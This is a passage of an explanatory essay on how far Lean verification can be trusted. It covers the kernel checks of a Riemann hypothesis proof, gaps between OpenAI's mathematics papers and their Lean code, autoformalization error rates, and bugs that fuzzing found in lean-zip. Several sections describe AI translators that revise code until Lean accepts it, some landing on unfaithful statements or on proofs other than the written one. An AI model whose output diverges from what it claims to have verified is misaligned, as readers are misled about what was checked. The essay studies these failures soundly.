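A library that compiles and ends with a theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis may still prove something else. The code could redefine a symbol in the theorem's statement somewhere in its 17 million lines, or include an altered copy of Mathlib. Sutherland ruled out an altered copy by checking that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 files that Mathlib depends on, matched the official versions byte for byte.

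For the rest, Buzzard recommends Comparator, which Anthropic had called the standard validation tool when reporting an earlier result by Claude on the zeta function. Comparator works from two files. The first, the challenge, imports only Mathlib and states each theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. The second is the export of the finished proof. Comparator confirms that each theorem has the same statement in both files, including the definitions behind it. It then checks that the proofs use only permitted axioms and passes them to one or more kernels. People need to read only the challenge, because nothing in the rest of the 17 million lines can change the statements in it.

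Unpacked, the exported challenge takes up 0.35 gigabytes, nearly all of it definitions from Mathlib, while the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. By the evening of 20 November, one run of Comparator had confirmed that the statements in the challenge and the proof matched and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison mode of Con-leche, Breitner's verified kernel, also confirmed all five theorems.

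The certificate the communities issued on 21 November covers only the Riemann hypothesis. For the other four theorems, Rubinstein shows the Lean statements and explains why they express what mathematicians mean. Newspapers often called these four the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", but they cover only Dirichlet L-functions, and number theorists also use that name for wider families.

### Does it rely on a kernel bug?

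After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, this question was not a formality. Alpöge's code also gave a specific reason to ask it. Some of its tactics, like the July exploit, bypass the checks that Lean's front end usually makes, which left the kernel as the only safeguard. Volunteers therefore ran as many kernels as they could. Sutherland's record for 20 November, as of 22:05 UTC, looks like this:

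| Checker | What it examined | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 175,187 compiled modules | accepted all | finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda | full export | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | full export | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | 175,187 compiled modules | accepted all | finished about 21:55 |
| Lean's official kernel | full export | no verdict | still running |

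Lean4lean stopped on five modules when it reached its step limit, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, though a newer version of con-leche did. These failures of completeness took up the volunteers' time but gave no reason to doubt the proof.

The communities' certificate lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Maier says that this run was still unfinished the morning after the certificate. The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module by then, so the unfinished run mattered little for the proof, but the certificate seems to have listed the kernel's acceptance of the export slightly too early. Buzzard was still waiting for Comparator to complete its kernel checks.

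A shorter proof, which Luke Sernau of Anthropic published with colleagues and Claude on 25 November, settled the matter. It is a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator's strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. His computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result in sandboxed runs. The challenge file hadn't changed, so nobody had to examine the statements again.

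### What the checks left to trust

Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on this evidence still assumes that Mathlib's definitions mean what experts believe they mean, that the program that exports proofs writes out the statements faithfully, that at least one kernel checked the proof correctly on working hardware, and that the extended set theory behind Lean's logic is consistent. Independent kernels and repeated runs on different machines make most of the technical failures very unlikely, but they can't show that the definitions are right, so people have to read those.

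A less obvious dependence is on Claude, which helped find the proof and wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used it to run their checks. Those checks would be worth much less if Claude's report were the only evidence of them. But nanoda and lean4lean are separate programs from con-leche, and Sutherland published the exported proof, its digital fingerprints and the commands for checking it. Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without using an AI model.

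Anthropic's interests also stopped mattering once the proof was checked. Alpöge made his announcement a day after the company's stock-market debut and acknowledged in it that the timing invited a cynical reading. The timing would have been a good reason to suspect an unchecked claim, but it has no bearing on whether the kernels accept the file. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was approximately zero.

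### A human proof posted the same day

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians had a second proposed proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) published a draft by Alessandro Masullo and described it as entirely human work, with no AI. The draft was 940 pages long, and Masullo said it represented 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusts, had studied it closely for months, and it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before announcing anything.

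About eight hours later, Vakil added an update saying that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of various AI models (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The draft may still be sound or repairable despite these reports, because AI models also flag errors that aren't there, and authors often fix real gaps in a long proof. But the episode shows that even a careful expert reading can establish little when most claims of the same kind are wrong. Suppose one claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 1,000 is right, and an expert approves every right one and 5% of the wrong ones. By the formula for imperfect checks, only about 2% of the approved proofs would be right. If a set of kernels let through one in a million wrong proofs, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be right. These figures are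 invented, but the gap between the two percentages explains why mathematicians trusted 17 million unread lines sooner than 940 pages that one of them had been reading for months.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked formal verification in a well-known paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, looking for simpler versions and using the theorem in other work, rather than by checking a chain of logical steps. This social process also brings mistakes to light. They argued that formal verifications of programs were too long and tedious for anyone to treat this way, and concluded that such verifications could not earn the confidence that a mathematical proof earns.

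As an argument about reliability, this fits the Riemann case poorly. Mathematicians did put the result through a social process, but it focused on the statement and the checkers. Specialists had reviewed Mathlib's definitions over more than a year. After the announcement, volunteers compiled the code, compared their exports, ran kernels by different authors and discussed every anomaly in public. De Millo and his co-authors were writing about programs, where their argument is much stronger because specifications can be as long and obscure as the programs themselves. It also remains strong in mathematics when the formal statement is too long for anyone to have read carefully.

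They also thought that mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede make this their main objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and that it must give them insight. By that standard, the Lean code is not a proof. They concede that mathematicians' written proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so they must want an explanation rather than greater certainty. The code, as released, did not provide an explanation.

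The best reply is that truth and understanding are valuable separately, and many uses of a theorem require only that it be true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Anyone who uses the test needs that hypothesis to be true but doesn't need to know why it is. Similarly, mathematicians can now delete the assumption from the many theorems that begin "assume the Riemann hypothesis" without understanding the proof.

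The reply is limited, though, because mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly for ideas they expected would solve other problems, and they can't learn those ideas from a certificate they can't read. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the work of extracting such ideas was unfinished on 20 November. Whether to withhold the word "proof" until that work is finished is a question about usage and doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true.

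### How far the explanation has got

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported a month earlier that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis.

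Readers of Alpöge's code made quick progress in understanding its outline. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces all the difficulty to one estimate. If the zeta function had a zero with real part β greater than 1/2, certain weighted sums over the primes up to x would have to rise by roughly x^β. The hard part of the proof constructs combinations of such sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout windows from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y and arbitrarily small ε. When ε is small enough, this bound rules out a rise of that size, so no such zero can exist. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any nontrivial zero with real part less than 1/2 with one whose real part is greater than 1/2, so all the nontrivial zeros must have real part exactly 1/2.

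Explaining why the ceiling holds is much harder. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, specialised to the zeta function, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language and proves none of them outright, so for that part a reader still depends on the Lean code. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. When the volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the five theorems didn't use, they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled.

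Sernau's rewriting did far better, and it includes a longer edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. Jay estimates from the ratio of code to text in Alpöge's version that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate is rough because compact code probably needs more explanation per line, but people have mastered proofs of that length before. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who expected the proof to hold up, still thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

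The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, responded on 4 December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and raises no doubt about the verification. But it also refers to a "required state of rigorous human understanding" that mathematicians have yet to reach. The institute wrote its prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it says their principles still hold: a solution must be correct and must win the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The institute set no date for a decision.

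## OpenAI's mathematics papers and the gap between paper and Lean code

Kevin Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false only because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so any attempt to prove it would expose the mistake. A proof attempt wouldn't expose a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove. Suppose the author writes that for all positive a, b and c there is some n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, when Fermat's claim was about every n ≥ 3. The weaker statement is true and has a short proof. If a or b is at least as large as c, the left side is always bigger. If c is larger than both, cⁿ exceeds the sum once n is large enough. Lean would rightly accept this proof, and the author could still name the result Fermat's Last Theorem in the file.

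Someone who knows Lean can find either mistake in two lines of code, but in October 2026 mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of formal statements to read, many of them much longer.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October, the company published 722 papers in 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The papers therefore covered about 9% of the problems the model was given, and each result took an average of three hours of computation.

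OpenAI announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which mentions a protocol for revising the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the material, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research of this kind. Buzzard still counted three retractions when he wrote about the release on Xena on 12 November.

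The published counts of papers with Lean code differ. Buzzard gives a share of around 45%, or about 325 papers, but also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues give 42% for complete Lean proofs. If all these figures count papers, they range from 40% to 45% of the 722 papers, and they could differ because one formalization can serve several papers on the same problem. If the 42% refers to the 372 problems, only about 156 problems have complete Lean proofs, which is hard to reconcile with 290 theorems.

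According to Buzzard's figures, OpenAI withdrew three of about 397 papers without Lean code and none of about 325 with it. This is very weak evidence for Lean. All three withdrawals trace back to one sign error, which had a 55% chance of falling among the papers without Lean code even if Lean made no difference. Zero failures in 325 papers is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%, slightly more than the 0.8% of papers without Lean code that OpenAI withdrew.

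The two groups may also have differed from the start. OpenAI may have formalized the results it trusted most, or those closest to what Mathlib already contains. A count of withdrawals also includes only errors that somebody found and considered fatal. If a paper's prose contains a sign error but its Lean proof of the same theorem is correct, the authors can fix the prose without withdrawing the paper.

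The reason to trust the papers with Lean code is therefore how the kernel works. If a sign error makes a theorem false, a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof of it. This check covers only the theorems stated in the code.

### Lean code without the main theorem

Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, in full generality. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. According to the conjecture, this number cannot fall when the algebraic system that describes the point is extended in a certain well-behaved way. The main theorem in the Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself.

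OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so these 38 cases aren't mistranslations. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of any paper with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight. If each of the other 252 theorems belongs to a different paper, only about 35% of the 722 papers have code that states their main result.

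Such code can still state the result wrongly. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers, nobody had yet answered whether the statements matched, or his other questions about compiling and checking the code, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects to treating the problems as solved on the day of the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the kernel check, so trusting it need not be an appeal to authority. His criticism applies better to the formal statements, because only a specialist who also knows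 Lean can judge whether some of them are faithful. Everyone else has to take a specialist's word for it, and a specialist may not have checked.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, a solution can break down in finite time, with some quantity becoming infinite. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow.

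OpenAI published a 166-page paper and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they don't contain the same proof.

A much smaller example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. They wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted ChatGPT's version might conclude that the original argument was right.

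To autoformalize a proof, an AI system usually takes a formal statement and a written proof, drafts Lean code, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns functions F(y₁, y₂) that repeat with period 1 in both directions and have average zero. At one point the proof has to undo the operation

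N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

which measures how fast a function changes along a fixed slanted direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper and the code bound the result as follows:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of the output, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code needs m + 5.

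The paper's count comes from splitting F into waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). Undoing N means dividing each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never zero, because √2 is irrational, but it can be as small as a fixed multiple of 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Each of the m derivatives of the output adds another factor of |k|, for a total of |k|^(m+1).

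The known derivatives of F have the opposite effect. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so each term in the final sum is at most a constant times 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, and the argument would fail.

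The Lean code proves its bound with a general lemma about waves, which uses four derivatives beyond the m + 1 already needed. The terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which is faster than necessary and requires an extra derivative.

The difference does not affect the breakdown theorem, because the functions in this step have derivatives of every order and the weaker bound is enough for the Lean proof. The paper's bound is also correct, since the wave argument is standard and needs only routine details to become a full proof. But a mathematician who applied the bound to a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives would be relying on the paper's argument, because Lean has checked only the version with m + 5.

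### A bound with another proof

The second mismatch goes deeper. It occurs in the proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. Both versions of the proof estimate how much π contributes within a region of size R:

Paper: |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

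Here B measures the size of w in the region, A measures how fast w varies there, and χ is a function that fades to zero outside it. Only the last terms of the two bounds agree, and the paper's bound doesn't involve A. Another inequality in the paper limits B in terms of A, but nothing limits A in terms of B, so the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one.

The extra A comes from a different method. Both proofs use Riesz transforms, operations that help express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The paper cites a published theorem about how these transforms act on functions whose size is measured by their 3/2 power. The Lean proof measures size by squares instead, where the corresponding fact follows easily, but it then needs a derivative of w to get back to the required estimate. The AI system probably chose this method to avoid formalizing the harder theorem. The Lean result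 is stronger than the paper's in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment.

As Bastounis and colleagues mention in a footnote, the whole argument is meant to show that w = 0. If w = 0, both sides of the paper's inequality are zero, so it holds trivially. The paper's bound is therefore true if the formal proof establishes the same fact about the same solutions. But Lean has not checked the paper's derivation of the bound, which cannot assume that w = 0.

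### What the mismatches put in doubt

Bastounis and colleagues state in a disclaimer that they are not claiming OpenAI's paper is wrong. They also accept the obvious reply to their findings, that the formal theorem stands whatever the paper's prose contains. A faithful formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts are enough for someone who wants to know only whether solutions can break down, even if the paper's 166 pages contain a different argument, a faulty one or none.

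In late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira listed comparing the formal statement with the mathematical claim as part of a review that was still incomplete. A commenter on Fortnow's post considered a wrongly coded statement more likely than a Lean bug, and presumed that people had carefully checked the statement by then. Given the stakes, they probably had, but a reader should try to find the name of someone who did the check rather than rely on that presumption.

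The mismatches matter more to people who use the paper for anything other than its main theorem. A mathematician who wants to borrow a lemma or adapt the method to other equations can rely on the Lean proof only if the relevant parts of the paper match the code. Bastounis and colleagues want such papers to go through the same peer review as any others. This is reasonable, although reviewers can now concentrate on whether the exposition is right, because an error in it would no longer cast doubt on the theorem.

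### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about autoformalization. In their summary, faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops).

Their example is a textbook that uses a number without proving that it exists. Take a polynomial equation that contains a parameter n, and let n* be the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. Let r = 1/(n* + 1). The textbook remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is obvious if n* exists.

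Lean can accept a proof even when n* does not exist, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, just as its zeta function has a made-up value at s = 1. For the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so n* does not exist. But a Lean version that uses Mathlib's function sets n* = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it could stop at this version.

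A translator that never makes this mistake must determine, for any such equation, whether n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every polynomial with nine or more unknowns besides n, even with an oracle for the halting problem. A program can solve the halting problem "in the limit" by guessing that another program will never stop and changing its guess if that program stops. The guess is eventually right, though nobody may know when it has become final. Deciding whether n* exists takes a limit of limits. The researchers add more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to construct problems that need any chosen number of nested limits.

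The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none exists. A translator that may decline can avoid the difficulty by requiring a proof that n* exists before using it, and declining if it doesn't find one. It would be incomplete, because it would reject some good texts, but it would never make this particular mistake. Bastounis and colleagues say that an autoformalizer must admit ignorance in many cases.

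One can also doubt that translation is the hard part. A person can translate a false sentence from French into English without discovering that it is false, and a Lean file could likewise state "n* exists" as a separate claim, mark its proof as missing with "sorry", and continue with the algebra. The file would be faithful to the textbook, and readers could see the gap. The translation is impossible only if Lean must accept the whole file without gaps, because the translator then has to prove the textbook's claims as well as translate them.

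Worst-case theorems like this one rarely determine what happens in practice. No program can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. Mathematicians likewise usually show that an object exists before they name it. The theorem rules out a translator that is perfect on all possible texts, but it gives no estimate of how often a translator will fail on ordinary ones.

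The researchers' work suggests that software can find some mistranslations quickly. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, about each of the two Navier–Stokes passages, and both times it described the mismatch after a little over three minutes. However, they had told it which passage to suspect, and they call the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming.

### Measured error rates

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects some mistranslations. If a problem has exactly one correct answer but Lean accepts two, the formal statement is wrong.

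In one example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The AI system that translated the problem into Lean left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean then accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 6, though it rejected 5.

To apply the test, Lin and colleagues leave a blank in the formal statement where the answer belongs and give the prover several candidates. During training, the prover gets twice the reward for a proof that works with two different answers, so it learns to look for statements that are too loose. They ran the test on 626 competition problems that each have a single answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol had written the formal statements, the test flagged 1.8% of them, about 11. For three smaller open-weight autoformalizers, it flagged at least 6.1%.

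Both figures are lower bounds because the test misses some faulty translations. If the translation had changed the candy problem to give each child 6, Lean would accept only the answer 2, and the test would not detect the error. The test also misses a loose statement if the prover fails to find a second proof. It raises no false alarms as long as the problem has exactly one answer and the two accepted values are unequal.

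Even an error rate of 1.8% can make accepted answers unreliable when most proposed answers are wrong. Suppose for simplicity that 1.8% of the formal statements are loose enough for Lean to accept any answer, that the rest are faithful, and that the prover finds every proof that exists. The whole check then has a false acceptance rate of 1.8%, even with a perfect kernel. By the formula for imperfect checks, about 99% of accepted answers are right if the model proposes the right answer 60% of the time, but only about 36% are right if it does so 1% of the time. The candy statement was less permissive than this assumes, but the test also misses other kinds of error.

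A formal statement can also fail to specify what counts as an answer. When asked to find all real numbers x with x² = 4, a prover can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this because it is true, even though it doesn't solve for x. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting the prover add new answers only if they are whole numbers or decimals.

Errors can be far more common when an AI system translates whole books. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined parts of the result. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had formal versions, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained and failed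 on everything else. These complaints concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. Meta had relied mainly on AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those models missed the errors.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to make such checks more reliable. Their system looks for the first error in a written proof. It divides the proof into small steps, because a Lean proof that A implies C doesn't show that the author's route from A to B to C is valid. For each suspicious step it writes a Lean statement, and a language model scores how well that statement preserves the meaning:

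score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall judgement

The system uses Lean's verdict as evidence only if the statement is faithful enough. The formula depends heavily on its last factor. If a statement omits one of four premises but is otherwise perfect, the square root is still about 0.87, even though omitting that premise may change the meaning entirely.

On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81% of cases, compared with 72% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75%. Some of the improvement may come from dividing the proofs into small steps, so these results don't show how much testing for faithfulness helped. The system was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the olympiad problems, and it relies on a language model to decide whether to accept Lean's evidence.

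### When the statement needs thousands of lines

In most of these examples, a careful reader could find the mistake by comparing a short problem with a short formal statement. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check this way. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

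The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in October 2026. The theorem itself takes only a few lines, but it refers to definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. The file that states it imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter for the theorem's meaning. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and as of November he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

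Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code for one sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no sound kernel could accept a proof of it. The mistake would show up in the same way as the 0 in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem.

This argument works only for mistakes that make the list too short. If the formal theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, extra entries do not make it false. A badly written definition of one infinite family might even include every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivially true. The length of Axiom's proof makes such a large error unlikely, but smaller ones could remain.

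Reading all 5,600 lines is the most direct remedy. People can also test the definitions by proving known facts from them, as Mathlib's contributors did for the zeta function. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gave any other number would be wrong.

Tests like this matter even more for statements that nobody has proved. Buzzard's other example is a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open Millennium Prize problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define. In November it needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If one of those lines makes the statement false, mathematicians might not suspect it when they fail to find a proof, because they already expect the conjecture to be hard to prove.

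## A verified compression library and the bugs outside its proof

A mathematician who formalizes a conjecture starts from a statement that experts already understand, but programmers rarely have one. They have a manual, some tests and a rough idea of what users want, and someone has to turn these into a specification before anyone can prove the program correct.

### What a correctness proof covers

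One simple way to compress a text is to replace each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so that AAAB becomes A3B1. Call this program encode, and let decode write the letters out again. An obvious specification is:

decode(encode(x)) = x for every text x

A short proof shows that the equation holds for every text, which would be impossible to test. An empty text has no runs, so encoding and decoding it gives an empty text again. If the equation holds for some text x, it also holds for x with an A added in front. When encode(x) starts with a run of A's, the new letter raises that run's count by one, and otherwise it adds a run of length one. In both cases decode writes one extra A and then the same letters as before. The same argument works for any other letter, and adding letters one at a time produces every text. Lean programs and proofs are written in the same language, so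 the kernel can check such an argument directly against the program's definition.

The specification doesn't require encode to make files smaller. Encode turns ABC into A1B1C1, which is twice as long. A checker would also accept two programs that just copy their input, because they satisfy the equation. No specification could require every file to shrink, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Some files would have to share a compressed version, and decode couldn't tell them apart. A useful specification might instead require the output to follow a published format that other programs can read.

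### How Claude wrote lean-zip

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean. Zlib is a C compression library used in countless systems. De Moura reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude had little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format and of DEFLATE, the compression method zlib uses. This version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress in late February.

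The main theorem has the same form as the toy specification. For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original without an error. De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of the proof, which allows the computation a fixed number of steps. Claude picked a size for which that number was enough, and a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. A month later, his slides for a talk in Minnesota, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), presented the code as proved "For every possible input", although the theorem doesn't cover inputs of one gigabyte or more.

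The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. A program that opens downloads or email attachments also receives damaged and malicious files, and the theorem doesn't limit what the decompressor does with those or how much time and memory it uses.

### What 106 million test runs found

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a short proof of False, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. His post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, explains that he first removed the theorems and documentation because he thought an agent that knew about the proofs might give up early.

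The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and records every crash. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, executed the code nearly 106 million times, and found two faults.

One was a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. A size calculation could exceed the largest number the computer can store, causing the runtime to reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take over a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug, whether or not the program running on it had a proof. A fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

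The other was a denial of service, a fault that lets an outsider crash a program or make it unusable. The module that opens ZIP archives reserved memory without checking a size it had read from the file. Lean-zip had no theorem about this module, so the bug violated no specification.

The fuzzers found no fault in the code that the proofs cover, but this is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Lean, like many other modern languages, prevents ordinary code from reading outside an array even if nobody has proved anything else about the program. Fuzzers that check for crashes and memory errors also don't detect when a decompressor returns the wrong data without crashing, which is the failure that the theorem rules out.

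### The earlier record

Gopinathan compares his result with an experiment on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 compiler bugs. In CompCert they found errors in the front end, which had no proof at the time. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found no case in which its verified parts translated a program wrongly.

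They did find a bug that the proof did not cover. CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction, so the verified compiler could produce an instruction that no PowerPC chip supports. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected it.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users. None were in the verified protocols themselves. Most were at the interfaces, where verified code relied on false assumptions about the network, the file system or other unverified code. The researchers then wrote a toolkit for testing these interfaces,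 which could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

Another remedy is to extend the proof across the interfaces. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, down to a model of the processor. The development has 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. If the agents write conflicting specifications for two parts of the system, the theorem about the whole system fails in Rocq, which exposes the mismatch. No proof can cover the outermost interface, between the model of the processor and the processor itself.

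### Fetzer's argument

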